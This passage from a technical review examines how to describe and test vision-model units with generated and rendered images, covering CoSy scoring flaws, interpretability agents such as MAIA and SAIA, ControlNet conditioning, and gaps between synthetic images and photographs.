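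The control set normally includes photographs of the described thing, but they hardly affect the AUC. ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs include 50 of school buses. Even if a unit responded more strongly to all 50 than to every generated bus, the AUC would fall by only 0.001.

### Checking CoSy against known answers

Each output unit of a classifier has a known description, the name of its category. Kopf and colleagues scored 50 output units from each of four ImageNet classifiers against their true names and against randomly chosen names.

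| Classifier | AUC, true name | AUC, random name | MAD, true name | MAD, random name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 6.46 | −0.11 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 7.11 | −0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.99 | 0.48 | 7.74 | −0.06 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 13.12 | 0.09 |

The check separates true names from random ones almost perfectly, but this is an easy comparison. A random name for a school-bus unit will usually be something like "teapot", which nobody would have proposed. The check leaves out wrong names that are much closer to the truth, such as "yellow lorry", and those are the ones that matter in practice. Output units are also the most favourable case, because they were trained to respond to exactly these categories.

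For the same four classifiers, Kopf and colleagues compared the output units' responses to generated images and to photographs of the same category. The median response was slightly higher for the generated images in every classifier, perhaps because the prompt specified a close-up, while many photographs show the object smaller or partly hidden. Kopf and colleagues consider the difference small because zero lies within one standard deviation of it across the 50 categories. But a standard deviation that large also means that the difference varies between categories, so it may be large for a particular unit even though the median is small. Inner units, which have no category name to compare with, could behave differently.

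The wording of the prompt also affects how closely the images resemble photographs and how varied they are. Kopf and colleagues tried five wordings and measured how similar the generated images were to photographs of the same category, using the embeddings of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. For ImageNet categories, the close-up prompt scored highest with Stable Diffusion XL (0.72) and "a painting of" scored lowest (0.64). For scene categories, such as rooms and landscapes, the plain "photo of" scored highest. The close-up prompt also made images of the same ImageNet category more alike, with an average similarity of 0.89, against 0.84 for "photo of". Since "photo of" was almost as close to real photographs (0.71), an experimenter who wants diversity might reasonably prefer it.

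Kopf and colleagues then scored existing labelling methods on inner units of six networks. MILAN's average AUC was between 0.44 and 0.65, not far from chance. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, which pick their labels from fixed lists, averaged between 0.73 and 0.96. MILAN often returned phrases such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which are hard for a generator to draw. A low CoSy score can therefore mean either that the description is wrong or that the generated pictures don't match it. Kopf and colleagues reply that a description ought to be understandable to people. That is fair for "similar patterns", but "white areas" is clear and may correctly describe a unit in an early layer.

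### Scores that favour narrow descriptions

CoSy has a more serious weakness in its scoring functions. Oikarinen and colleagues put 18 measures for scoring descriptions through two sanity checks. Both start from a correct description and a record of which images fit it. The missing-labels test deletes half of these labels at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds wrong labels until there are twice as many, which imitates one that is too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Oikarinen and colleagues pass a measure if its score falls noticeably for more than 90% of units, both in real networks and in simulated ones. These are some of their results for real networks:

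| Measure | Score falls when labels are missing | Score falls when labels are extra |
|---|---|---|
| AUC as CoSy uses it | 52.8% of units | 100.0% |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% |

Correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score, intersection over union and the area under the precision-recall curve passed both tests. MAD and the form of AUC used in CoSy failed the first test.

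For example, if a unit responds to every yellow vehicle, fifty generated pictures of yellow vehicles would activate it more strongly than nearly all the control photographs, and so would fifty pictures of school buses. Both descriptions would get an AUC near 1, although "school bus" leaves out yellow taxis and lorries. Generating more pictures of school buses would not expose the omission, because every school bus is a yellow vehicle and activates the unit.

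CoSy can't simply switch to a better measure such as correlation, which requires labels showing which control photographs fit the description. A prompt provides labels only for the images made from it. A measure that ignores missing labels is therefore the natural choice for generated images, as Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge, but they advise against relying on it alone. One remedy is to measure precision (the share of fitting images that activate the unit) on generated images and recall (the share of activating images that fit) on photographs, then combine the two in an F1-score. Another is to have a second model judge whether the description fits each image, whatever its source.

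The same caution applies to the method of Ji and colleagues, which tests its own descriptions of units. It sets aside units without a clear preference, clusters the photographs that most strongly activate each remaining unit, and picks two candidate phrases for each cluster. A diffusion model then generates pictures from each phrase. A phrase's activation rate is the share of its pictures that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of ordinary photographs do. For one unit of a ResNet-18 classifier, "curly dense coat" reached 0.98 and a phrase about small round beards reached 0.26, so the method rejected the second phrase.

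For the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86%, compared with 45% to 58% for descriptions from six other methods. But the method discards descriptions whose rate is below the initial average and then averages the rest, so some of this lead comes from selecting descriptions by the same measure it reports. Without this step, the average was 73%. The activation rate is also a form of precision, so it can't be used to tell whether a description is too narrow.

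Ji and colleagues also tried a network trained on satellite images. The rate was 75%, compared with 84% for a network trained on ordinary scenes, and the generated pictures looked quite different from real aerial views. The claim that a generator can draw any description holds best for the kinds of picture that are common in its training data.

### Agents that write their own prompts

CoSy tests a finished description, whereas a person studying a unit would look at the first results and then decide what to try next. Rott Shaham and colleagues automated this process in 2024 with MAIA (Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent). MAIA is a language model that also takes images as input, GPT-4V in the original version. It writes short programs that call a set of tools, receives the images and the unit's responses, and repeats this until it settles on a description.

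One of MAIA's tools returns the 15 ImageNet photographs that activate the unit most. Another sends prompts to Stable Diffusion, and a third edits an existing picture according to an instruction. To limit confirmation bias, MAIA can also have a copy of the language model with no record of the experiment describe the images. MAIA often starts a run with the photographs, forms a guess from them, and then tests it with prompts and edits.

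Rott Shaham and colleagues evaluated MAIA on 100 units from each of three vision models. They compared its descriptions with those of MILAN and, for a quarter of the units, with those of human experts who used the same tools. For each description, a language model wrote seven prompts that should activate the unit and seven unrelated ones. From the pool of all 42 prompts, a second language model then picked the seven that best fitted each description and the seven that fitted it least. Another generator, DALL-E 3, drew the pictures. Pictures from the prompts that best fitted MAIA's descriptions activated the units more than those for MILAN's in all three models, and often about as much as those for the experts'.

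This measure is close to MAD, so it could favour narrow descriptions, but the common pool reduces that risk somewhat. Suppose a unit responds to trains and dogs, and one method's description mentions only trains. If another method's description mentions dogs, the pool will contain dog prompts, and pictures of dogs may then appear among the first method's supposedly neutral pictures and activate the unit. The pool doesn't help if none of the methods' descriptions mention dogs.

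A second evaluation used artificial units whose true descriptions were known. Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 of them from an object detector and a segmentation model, which together find whatever a text specifies. Some units responded to one thing, some to either of two things, and some to one thing only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges saw the true description and two candidate descriptions. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's in 73% of trials and to the experts' in 53%, and they preferred the experts' to MILAN's in 83%.

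Removing either the photographs or the generated images made MAIA perform worse, so neither source could fully replace the other. Replacing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3 improved the descriptions, which suggests that image quality was limiting MAIA's performance. Rott Shaham and colleagues also report that MAIA still needed human supervision, because it was prone to confirmation bias and to drawing conclusions from a few images.

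The descriptions also helped make a classifier less dependent on backgrounds. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a classifier on generated pictures of four dog breeds, each usually shown against its own kind of background. MAIA examined 50 of its final-layer units and selected 22 that seemed to respond to a breed whatever the background. A new classifier trained on only those 22 units was 83.7% accurate when the backgrounds were switched, compared with 73.1% for the original and 78.6% for one that used units selected from MILAN's descriptions. Labs still use agents of this type. *AnyBottle* (2026), for example, gives a version of MAIA up to 25 rounds of small experiments, each with one to three prompts or edits, to label a single feature.

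SAIA, a 2025 agent by Li and colleagues, examines a classifier's or detector's score for an object and also tests its own conclusion. Once the agent has settled on an attribute, a separate language model writes prompts for pictures of the object with and without it, and the tested model scores both sets. If the average scores are too close, SAIA gets the results and starts another round. Li and colleagues allow up to ten rounds, but most runs stop after two to four.

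To test SAIA, Li and colleagues built 130 recognition models with known biases. Each combines an object detector with a second model that checks for an attribute. One, for example, gives its full score only to blue buses and a reduced score to buses of other colours. On average, SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' scores better with each round. They also predicted the scores better than descriptions from MAIA-style agents without the self-test, even when ten such agents were run and the best answer was kept.

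Combinations of attributes were harder. Five further models required two attributes together, such as a red bus in a city, and SAIA found both attributes in four of them. Five others accepted either of two attributes, and SAIA found both in only one of them. MAIA did not find both in any of the ten. Li and colleagues think that SAIA stops looking once it finds one sufficient attribute. It described a bench detector that accepted either wood or a beach as responding to "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". An agent's description may therefore be unreliable if the unit responds to several unrelated things.

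Li and colleagues also tested SAIA with a deliberately impaired generator. When they replaced half of SAIA's prompts with empty ones, SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials and ignored the images or changed its approach. In another test, SAIA examined a tie detector that favoured men, while the generator drew men for a set share of the prompts that specified "a person". SAIA found the bias at every share tested but needed more rounds when the generator mostly drew men.

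SAIA's conclusions about two widely used models, CLIP and the object detector YOLOv8, also held for real photographs. Li and colleagues sorted photographs by whether they had the attribute SAIA had named and compared the average scores of the two groups.

| Object and model | Generated images, with / without the attribute | Photographs, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, CLIP | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
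| Scientist, CLIP | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| Wine glass, CLIP | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Biker, YOLOv8 | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| Pedestrian, YOLOv8 | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The effect has the same direction on generated images and photographs in all five cases, but on photographs it is smaller for CLIP and larger for YOLOv8. Some of the difference must come from the photographs themselves, since street photographs with a crosswalk, the attribute SAIA identified for pedestrians, differ from those without one in many other ways. The generated images were reliable for identifying which attribute mattered but poor for estimating the size of its effect.

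### Descriptions of monkey neurons

The largest demonstration comes from neuroscience. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, tried to describe neurons in the macaque visual cortex in words and checked the descriptions with generated images. The neurons were in V1, the primary visual cortex, and V4, an intermediate area. Like Elumalai and colleagues, they replaced the animal with a digital twin, a network that predicts each recorded neuron's response to an image.

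The V4 twin starts from a ResNet-50 already trained to classify photographs, whose weights stay fixed. For each neuron, training finds a weighted sum of the network's features that matches the responses recorded while monkeys looked at natural images. Lad and colleagues kept only neurons whose predicted and recorded responses to new images had a correlation above 0.4. This left 205 neurons in V4, about half of those recorded, and 438 in V1.

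They then tested each neuron as follows.

1. The twin predicts the neuron's response to 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, and the program keeps the 15 highest and, for most neurons, the 15 lowest.
2. The language model Gemini 3.0 Pro writes a detailed caption for each of these photographs, then condenses each set of captions into a description of what excites or suppresses the neuron.
3. Gemini turns the description into several prompts, and the generator Imagen 4.0 draws them.
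4. A search program rotates, enlarges and shifts each picture to find the arrangement with the strongest predicted effect.

For 96.1% of V4 neurons, the best picture produced a predicted response above the 95th percentile of responses to natural images. Random photographs that went through the same search passed that threshold for only 8.8% of neurons. At the 99th percentile, the figures were 84.4% and 0%. The descriptions of suppressive features worked equally well in V4, where predicted responses fell below the 5th percentile for 97.6% of the tested neurons. In V1 they did so for only 56.6%, perhaps because words can't describe orientations and spacings precisely enough.

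The 96.1% is the share of neurons whose single best picture passed, not the share of pictures that passed. A picture could also pass and still leave the neuron far below its strongest responses. About 60,000 of the 1.2 million photographs lie above the 95th-percentile threshold, whereas each description came from the top 15. Because the comparison was with random photographs, the test doesn't show that a description works better than a similar but wrong one.

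A more basic gap is that nobody showed the generated images to a monkey, so the study's findings are unproved in live animals. Lad and colleagues point out that earlier experiments in live animals confirmed the predictions of similar twins, which is encouraging, but the images here may lie outside the range in which this twin is accurate. The captioning model, the generator and the twin's ResNet were also all trained on photographs much like ImageNet's, and the images for the search came from ImageNet itself. All of these models handle features common in such photographs easily, so their outputs may match one another better than they match the neuron's responses. Random photographs share that advantage and did far worse, so the descriptions must contain some real information about the twin's neurons, though it is unknown whether that information holds for other kinds of image.

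The doubts about the animal matter less for research on vision models, because each neuron in the V4 twin is a unit of a vision model and the study measured its responses directly. The study shows that images generated from short descriptions can strongly drive hundreds of such units.

### The school bus in words

The rendered grid did not show whether the school-bus unit responds to the amount of yellow or to long yellow vehicles. Prompts can settle this without camera control, because they can produce images with a lot of yellow and no vehicle. The average responses here are again invented.

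| Prompt | If the amount of yellow matters | If long yellow vehicles matter | Average response |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus in a suburban street, from the side | high | high | 10 |
| Yellow goods train crossing a snowfield | high | high | 9 |
| Yellow taxi, close up | high | low | 3 |
| Field of rapeseed in flower | high | low | 1 |
| Yellow front door, close up | high | low | 1 |

The rapeseed and the door rule out the amount of yellow as the explanation, and the train shows that the vehicle doesn't have to be a bus. None of these objects was in the rendered set. CoSy would not have included the train, because it would have scored "school bus" with pictures of school buses alone and given that description an AUC near 1. So an experimenter should write prompts for things that a proposed description excludes as well as things it covers.

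An edit tests colour better than a new prompt, which also changes the bus and the street. The experimenter can take one of the 15 strongest photographs and instruct the model to "change the color of the bus to blue". If the edit succeeds, the road, the angle and the lettering stay the same, and the drop in response measures the effect of colour for that bus. Repeating this on all 15 photographs gives 15 matched pairs that start from real scenes. The experimenter can test the lettering in the same way, by asking the model to replace the words with plain yellow paint. Li and colleagues tell their agent to phrase edits as replacements because instructions to remove something often fail. Someone still has to check each edited image before using it.

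Text prompts control viewpoint poorly. Suppose the unit responds with 10 to buses from the side and 3 to buses from the front. Between the two prompts, the yellow area, the length of the bus in the picture and the visible parts, such as the row of windows, all change at once, and the generator also picks a new bus and a new street. The experimenter can't tell from the pictures which of these the unit depends on. Prompts also can't reliably specify a bus turned by 30 degrees, so someone would have to estimate the angles afterwards to plot a tuning curve. The experimenter could generate several hundred buses, measure the yellow area in each and compare only those that match, but buses with equal areas at different angles would still tend to differ in distance and setting, as they do in photographs. The search that Lad and colleagues added to make up for imprecise prompts doesn't help either,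 because it can tilt, enlarge or shift the finished picture but can't turn the bus towards the camera.

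## The case for steering a diffusion model with a rendered scene

A renderer can turn the school bus by exactly 30 degrees, but someone has to build the street. A text-to-image model draws a convincing street but can't reliably turn the bus. A hybrid image divides the work between them. The renderer computes a conditioning map from a 3D scene, which fixes the geometry, and a diffusion model steered by that map draws the colours, materials, light and surroundings. In the notation used so far,

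x = G(prompt, seed, m(θ)),

where θ is the list of scene parameters and m(θ) is the map.

The labels also come from θ. If the camera is 30 degrees off the nose of the bus, the experimenter can record 30 degrees for every image generated from that map, whatever the prompt and seed. That label is correct for a render, but for a hybrid image it is correct only if the diffusion model followed the map.

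### How ControlNet works

Most hybrid methods rely on ControlNet, which Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023) introduced in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* as a way to give a trained generator a new kind of input. The largest datasets for tasks such as estimating surface shape hold about 100,000 images, some 50,000 times fewer than the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. Retraining the whole generator on so few images could make it forget much of what it had learned. ControlNet avoids this in four steps.

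1. The network that predicts the noise in Stable Diffusion has 12 encoder blocks, a middle block and 12 decoder blocks. ControlNet freezes all 25, so training can't change them.
2. It adds a trainable copy of the encoder blocks and the middle block.
3. A small network of four layers shrinks the map from 512 by 512 pixels to the 64 by 64 grid of the latent. The copy processes the result together with the noisy latent and the prompt.
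4. ControlNet adds the copy's outputs to the signals that the frozen encoder and middle block send to the decoder.

For a single block with input h, the combined output is

y = F(h; Θ) + Z₂(F(h + Z₁(m); Θ′)).

F is the block's computation, Θ the frozen weights, Θ′ the copy's weights and m the shrunken map. Z₁ and Z₂ are connections that multiply the features at each position by a matrix and add an offset. These matrices and offsets start at zero, so the second term is zero when training begins and the generator produces the same images as before.

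A connection that starts at zero can still learn. For a simple connection z = wh + b, the gradient with respect to w is proportional to h, which is not zero even when w is. Z₂ therefore changes at the first training step, and gradients then also reach the copy and Z₁. When Zhang and colleagues initialized the connections randomly instead, the results became about as poor as those of a version that replaced each copied block with a single layer.

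Training uses the same noise-prediction task as before, with a map for each captioned image. Half of the captions are blank, which trains the copy to recognise objects from the map alone. The generator starts to follow the maps quite suddenly, usually within 10,000 steps. A depth version was trained on 200,000 images in five days on one consumer graphics card. Twelve people did no better than chance at telling its pictures from those of an industrial model trained on more than 12 million images. A research group that needs an unusual kind of map can therefore train its own ControlNet.

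Guidance amplifies the difference between a prediction made with the prompt and one made without it. If both predictions use the map, guidance amplifies only the prompt's effect, and it does nothing when the prompt is empty. If only the prediction made with the prompt uses the map, guidance amplifies the map's effect too. Programs differ in this, so an experimenter should record which predictions use the map, along with the prompt and seed.

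### The conditioning weight

Users can also scale the copy's contribution by a conditioning weight λ, which multiplies the second term of the formula. At λ = 0 the map has no effect and the program is an ordinary text-to-image model. At λ = 1 the map has the strength it had in training.

In *AC3S*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) generated series of images with λ from 0.3 to 1. Below some threshold the map seemed to have hardly any effect, and just above it the object took the requested pose, rather than turning towards it gradually. Realism declined gradually as λ rose, with simpler textures and duller backgrounds. The best setting is therefore the lowest λ above the threshold, but the threshold varies between categories and even between seeds for the same map.

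AC3S chooses λ automatically. It generates the same image at eight values of λ, sorts the results into two groups by their pixels, and picks the lowest λ whose image falls in the same group as the image for λ = 1. A small network then learns to predict this value for later images without generating all eight versions.

That is sensible for making training data, but it could distort a tuning curve. If head-on buses needed a higher λ than side-on ones, they would also have plainer textures, and a unit that responds to texture would appear to be tuned to the side view. Using one λ for the whole curve, high enough for every angle, is safer but loses some realism.

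### Starting from the render

Image-to-image generation is an older way to use a render, and it needs no extra training. Meng, He and colleagues (2021), in *SDEdit*, start from a guide image, add noise to it, and let the diffusion model remove the noise. For a latent diffusion model, the starting point is

z_t = √α_t · z_render + √(1 − α_t) · ε,

where z_render is the encoded render and ε is Gaussian noise. The denoising strength is the share of the process that the program then runs. With 50 steps and a strength of 0.6, it adds as much noise as would remain after step 20 and runs the last 30 steps. A strength of 0 returns the render, and a strength of 1 gives a picture that owes nothing to it.

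A higher strength makes the result more realistic but less like the guide. Meng and colleagues measured both on images generated from coarse coloured strokes and found that strengths between 0.3 and 0.6 worked well. A good render is much closer to a photograph than a few strokes are, so a lower strength is probably enough.

ControlNet with a depth map carries over the shape of the bus but not its colour. Image-to-image generation carries over the pixels, so a render of a blue bus tends to stay blue. This is useful if the experimenter wants to set the colour in the scene file, but it makes the render's flat shading harder to remove. The two methods can be combined by starting from the noisy render and using the depth map as a constraint throughout. Meng and colleagues describe a mask that keeps chosen parts of the guide unchanged, so an experimenter could keep the rendered bus and repaint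 only the street.

### What each kind of map fixes

A depth map records how far the surface at each pixel is from the camera. It fixes the outline, position, size and viewpoint of the bus, but leaves colour, material and lighting open. *Material fictions*, a study of how people perceive materials, used three depth maps and varied the prompt to generate each shape in 32 materials. Lettering painted on a flat panel doesn't appear in the depth map, so it is also left to the generator. Commonly used depth maps record only relative distance, so a toy bus close to the camera and a real one far away can give much the same map.

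Normal maps record the direction a surface faces. They capture shallow relief, such as the ribs along the side of a bus, that would hardly show in a depth map covering a whole street. But two parallel walls have the same normals however far apart they are, so the distances between separate objects remain uncertain. Like depth maps, normal maps don't constrain colour or lighting.

Edge maps mark where brightness changes sharply, so they fix outlines and inner lines but not the colour on either side. Which edges appear depends on the render. The pipeline in *Synthetic plant disease image generation to improve segmentation tasks in low-resource settings* uses edges from a Blender render of a leaf to keep the veins and diseased spots in place. For the school bus, edges from a textured render could cause problems because they would include the lettering and the borders of shadows. An experimenter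 who wants those to vary should take the edges from a render without textures or cast shadows.

A segmentation map gives each pixel a category, such as bus, road or sky. It fixes where each category appears in the image, but not the form inside each outline. A bus seen from the front fills almost the same region as one seen from behind, and two overlapping buses merge into one region unless the map also separates individual objects.

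Box layouts constrain the generator even less. The experimenter places a 3D box for each object, and the program usually turns the boxes into a depth map. The boxes roughly fix each object's position, size and orientation, but leave its shape to the generator. The experimenter doesn't need detailed 3D models, and so avoids the most laborious part of rendering. However, a plain box looks the same from both ends, so only the prompt can determine which end of a bus is the front.

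Body pose maps are drawings of a skeleton, with a dot for each joint and a line for each limb. They fix the joints' positions in the picture and leave clothing, build and background free. A flat skeleton doesn't show whether a forearm points towards the camera or away from it, which is one reason to add a depth map. The two maps can be used together by adding the outputs of their ControlNets.

A renderer can save all of these maps from the same scene, exactly aligned. That doesn't guarantee better pictures, because ControlNets are trained on maps that other programs estimated from photographs, and a perfect depth map with nothing behind the object is unlike those.

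### One object from many angles

The best-known pipeline of this kind is 3D-DST, which Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Generating Images with 3D Annotations Using Diffusion Models*. For each category, they collected about 30 3D models and rendered them in Blender from many directions and distances. The materials and backgrounds did not matter in these renders, which an edge detector turned into edge maps. The language model LLaMA expanded the category name and the 3D model's keywords into a prompt with details such as colours and surroundings. Stable Diffusion with ControlNet then generated an image from the prompt and the edge map. The categories include school buses, shown from all sides.

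Edge maps gave better-looking pictures than depth maps, whether the depth came from Blender or from a program that estimates it. The maps also corrected a bias toward certain viewing angles, which were much more common than others in a sample of 120 cars and buses made from prompts alone. 3D-DST's images were spread more evenly across angles.

Ma and colleagues tested the images as training data. They pretrained classifiers on 2,500 synthetic images per category, then trained them on photographs from 100 ImageNet categories. Some of the accuracies, in per cent:

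| Images used for pretraining | DeiT-S, photographs | DeiT-S, artworks | ConvNeXt-S, photographs | ConvNeXt-S, artworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.56 | 49.61 | 91.34 | 67.19 |
| Generated from prompts alone | 84.80 | 50.83 | 91.26 | 67.50 |
| Rendered objects pasted on photographs | 84.96 | 50.92 | 91.50 | 68.42 |
| Objects rendered in 3D surroundings | 87.50 | 54.81 | 91.66 | 68.17 |
| 3D-DST | 88.96 | 56.65 | 92.18 | 69.69 |

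The hybrid images score highest in every column. For DeiT-S on photographs, though, renders with good surroundings give two-thirds of the gain without a diffusion model. The same generator steered by edges from ImageNet photographs reached only 85.20, so much of the benefit probably comes from the range of viewpoints the 3D models provide.

The fact that the images are useful for training is only weak evidence that they would make good probes. Human evaluators judged that only about 75% of 3D-DST's images matched both the prompt and the edge map. The failures included unusual views, such as cars from below. A classifier can learn from a set with many such errors, but they distort a tuning curve more easily. Suppose the school-bus unit's average response is 10 for side views and 3 for head-on views. If a quarter of the images labelled "head-on" really showed the side, the measured head-on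 average would be 4.75.

To remove wrongly posed images, Ma and colleagues split the set into several parts, trained a pose estimator on all but one, and applied it to the part left out, repeating this for each part. They discarded an image if the estimator had little confidence in its labeled pose. For buses, this raised the estimators' accuracy on held-out images from 59.5% to 66.0%. Some of that rise is automatic, because the filter removes the images on which such estimators do badly. The accuracy of an estimator trained on real photographs, which is a more independent check, rose only from 65.8% to 67.1%.

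The filter has two weaknesses for probing. It can discard correct images, and if it does this more often at rare angles, the evenly spread viewpoints become uneven again. It can also miss a consistent error. If the generator drew every rear view of a bus as a front view, the estimators would learn to match rear-view labels with front views and would accept all of those images.

AC3S follows the same plan, with its automatic λ and with prompts that a group of language-model agents writes to match the render. It also discards images that look too unlike the render in greyscale. Ji and colleagues compared it with 3D-DST by the Fréchet inception distance, a statistical measure of how much a set of images differs from photographs. The distance was 87.19 for 3D-DST, 77.53 with the automatic λ alone and 71.24 for the full AC3S method. Pose estimators trained only on AC3S images estimated the orientation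 of 47.91% of photographed cars to within 30 degrees, against 7.05% for those trained only on 3D-DST images. Random guesses would be that close about 17% of the time, so something besides image quality may have gone wrong in the 3D-DST run.

### A body at a desk

In *Synthetic Child*, Zeng (2026) wanted to train a small model to detect how a child sits at a desk without collecting new photographs of children. A 3D body model with a child's proportions is placed in one of ten postures in Blender, such as leaning left or lying on the desk. Random changes of 3 to 12 degrees at the joints vary the posture, within limits that keep elbows from bending backwards. Blender saves a depth map and the position of every joint.

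The program draws the skeleton map directly from those stored positions, which avoids the errors that other pipelines introduce by running a pose detector on an image. The skeleton and the depth map then steer FLUX.1, a more recent generator than Stable Diffusion, with weights of 1.1 and 0.5, so the skeleton has more influence. Prompts combine randomly chosen ages, clothes, hairstyles and rooms.

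A separate detector then finds the joints in each of the 12,000 generated pictures. An image passes if the detector is confident about every joint, every joint lies within 15% of the diagonal of a box around the body from its intended place, and the posture still counts as the intended one. This check and a brief manual review removed only about 100 images. But the distance limit is loose. If the diagonal is 500 pixels, an elbow can be 75 pixels off and still pass, so the filter catches missing limbs rather than small errors of pose.

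Training on these images raised the model's average precision, a score out of 100 for locating joints, from 58.7 to 71.2 on about 300 photographs of real children. Without the depth map the score was 68.1, and without the filter it was 67.8. In early trials, training on the plain Blender renders gave worse results than no extra training, although Zeng gives no figures. The photographs show just four children, and there are no confidence intervals, so the drops of about three points are uncertain. The gain of 12.5 points is more convincing, but it comes from comparing a model trained on child images with one trained mostly on adults, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of the diffusion step.

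### Several objects in one scene

A single prompt for a whole scene can attach a description to the wrong object. Rigo, Stornaiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *POCI-Diff*, give each object its own 3D box and its own prompt. A depth map of all the boxes steers a ControlNet, while separate denoising processes run in parallel for the objects and the background. After each step the program merges their latents,

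z = Σᵢ ẑᵢ ⊙ Mᵢ,

where ẑᵢ is the latent for object i, Mᵢ is a mask of the region in which its box is visible, and ⊙ multiplies them position by position. All the processes continue from the merged latent, which helps the objects fit together. To move an object, the program redraws it in the new box, using the old picture as a reference for its appearance, and fills the gap with background.

The test used 100 layouts of two objects, with five seeds each. An object detector checked whether everything requested was present and how well each object overlapped its box.

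| Method | All objects present | Average overlap with the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| POCI-Diff | 78.3% | 0.728 |
| Build-a-Scene, which inserts objects one at a time | 53.5% | 0.772 |
| LooseControl, one prompt for all the boxes | 24.3% | 0.633 |
| Layout-Guidance, flat boxes only | 48.2% | 0.425 |

POCI-Diff draws the requested objects much more often, but Build-a-Scene places them slightly more accurately. In a separate comparison of edited scenes, 50 people preferred POCI-Diff's pictures 77% of the time, though they judged how well the scene fitted together rather than whether it matched the layout.

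When probing a model, an experimenter can use this method to add, remove or move one object while most of the scene stays the same. This helps test whether a unit responds to a dog only when a leash is present, or to a bus only beside a kerb. However, the detector found at least one object missing from more than a fifth of these two-object pictures, so the experimenter would have to check for missing objects before comparing responses.

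### No tests on individual units yet

No published study appears to have tested individual units with images steered by rendered maps, although the tools have existed since 2023. Several recent methods come close. *DEXTER* (2025) optimises a text prompt until the image Stable Diffusion generates from it strongly activates a chosen neuron of a classifier, but it controls the image through text alone. BrainTRACE, the method in *From Activation to Specificity* (2026), generates and edits images to separate a concept from what usually accompanies it, but uses them to study predicted brain-scan responses rather than units of a vision model.

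Lad and colleagues rotated every finished picture through a full circle because their text-to-image model had no way to draw an edge at the orientation a V1 neuron prefers. An edge map could have made this unnecessary. Elumalai and colleagues had the 3D shapes but rendered them plainly. They also tried to reconstruct 3D shapes from diffusion-made images that excite the V4 units, but the program they used produced no meaningful shapes. This suggests that an experimenter who wants to control geometry should start with the scene.

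### The school bus with one depth map

The text prompts suggested that the school-bus unit responds to long yellow vehicles. A single side-view depth map of the bus fixes its shape, size and angle while colour, setting and light vary. Four prompts with four seeds each give 16 images. The unit's responses here are invented.

| Prompt | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
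| Yellow school bus, suburban street, daylight | 11 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Yellow school bus, snowfield, daylight | 10 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Yellow school bus, suburban street, night | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Blue school bus, suburban street, daylight | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

Each row shows how much the response varies with details that nobody specified, such as the trim of the bus or the houses behind it. In the first row the range is 2, so the drop of 4 at night is probably real. The snowfield makes no difference. The four images in a column use the same seed, so they start from the same noise and may share some of their layout, but the match is loose because the prompt affects every step.

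The 5 in the last row needs an explanation. The experimenter can use the renderer's mask of the bus to measure the colour inside its outline in all 16 pictures. Suppose the third blue bus has a broad yellow stripe and the other three have none. Without that picture, the average for blue is 1. The experimenter should measure the colours before looking at the responses, because checking only the surprising pictures would tend to remove those that contradict the hypothesis. The same measurement shows how much darker the yellow paint is at night, which may be why the response falls.

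To get a tuning curve for viewpoint, one can render ten depth maps, from head-on to side-on in ten-degree steps, and generate 20 images from each, using the first prompt with 20 different seeds. If the responses at each angle have a standard deviation of 2, the average of 20 has a standard error of 0.45, which is small enough to reveal a curve that rises from 3 to 10. Every image shows a differently painted bus in a different street, so the curve doesn't depend on the look of one 3D model, although all the buses have the same shape. The prompt for the head-on views should mention the front of the bus, since the depth map alone may not distinguish it clearly from the back.

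A depth map can't help if the generator keeps drawing yellow buses when the prompt asks for blue ones. The experimenter can instead paint the 3D bus blue, render it in colour, and start image-to-image generation from that render, keeping the depth map. At a low denoising strength the bus should stay blue but may still look like a render, so the experimenter may want to try several strengths and measure the colour at each.

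## Do units respond to synthetic images as they do to photographs?

A rendered school bus's artificial look matters only if the unit responds differently to the render than to a photograph of the same bus. The larger someone expects that difference to be, the more willing they will be to give up exact control for natural-looking images, even if some of those images show the wrong thing. Most of the evidence concerns a classifier's final answer, but a few measurements from 2026 are of units inside the network.

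### A shift or a change of shape

For a factor with value t, the domain gap is

d(t) = f_syn(t) − f_photo(t),

where f_syn(t) and f_photo(t) are the unit's average responses to synthetic images and to photographs with that value. A gap that is the same for every t is a constant shift, and one that varies with t is an interaction between the factor and the source of the images. Here are some invented responses to a yellow bus at four angles.

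| Images | 0° (head-on) | 30° | 60° | 90° (side-on) | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 3 | 5 | 9 | 11 | |
| Renders, constant shift | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 | −2 |
| Renders, interaction | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | −2 |

Both sets of renders lower the response by 2 on average. In one set the drop is the same at every angle, so the response still rises by 8 from head-on to side-on. In the other the drop varies with angle, and the response rises by only 3 and seems almost unaffected by angle beyond 30 degrees. The drop could vary in this way if the unit responds partly to reflections in the side windows and the renderer draws those windows flat grey. The two cases can't be told apart if a study reports only the average gap.

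One way to distinguish the constant shift from the interaction is to divide the variance of d(t) by the variance of the photographic curve. This ratio is 0 for the constant shift and 4.5 / 10 = 0.45 for the interaction. The correlation between the two curves is less sensitive to the interaction. It is still 0.90, even though the rise has shrunk by more than half.

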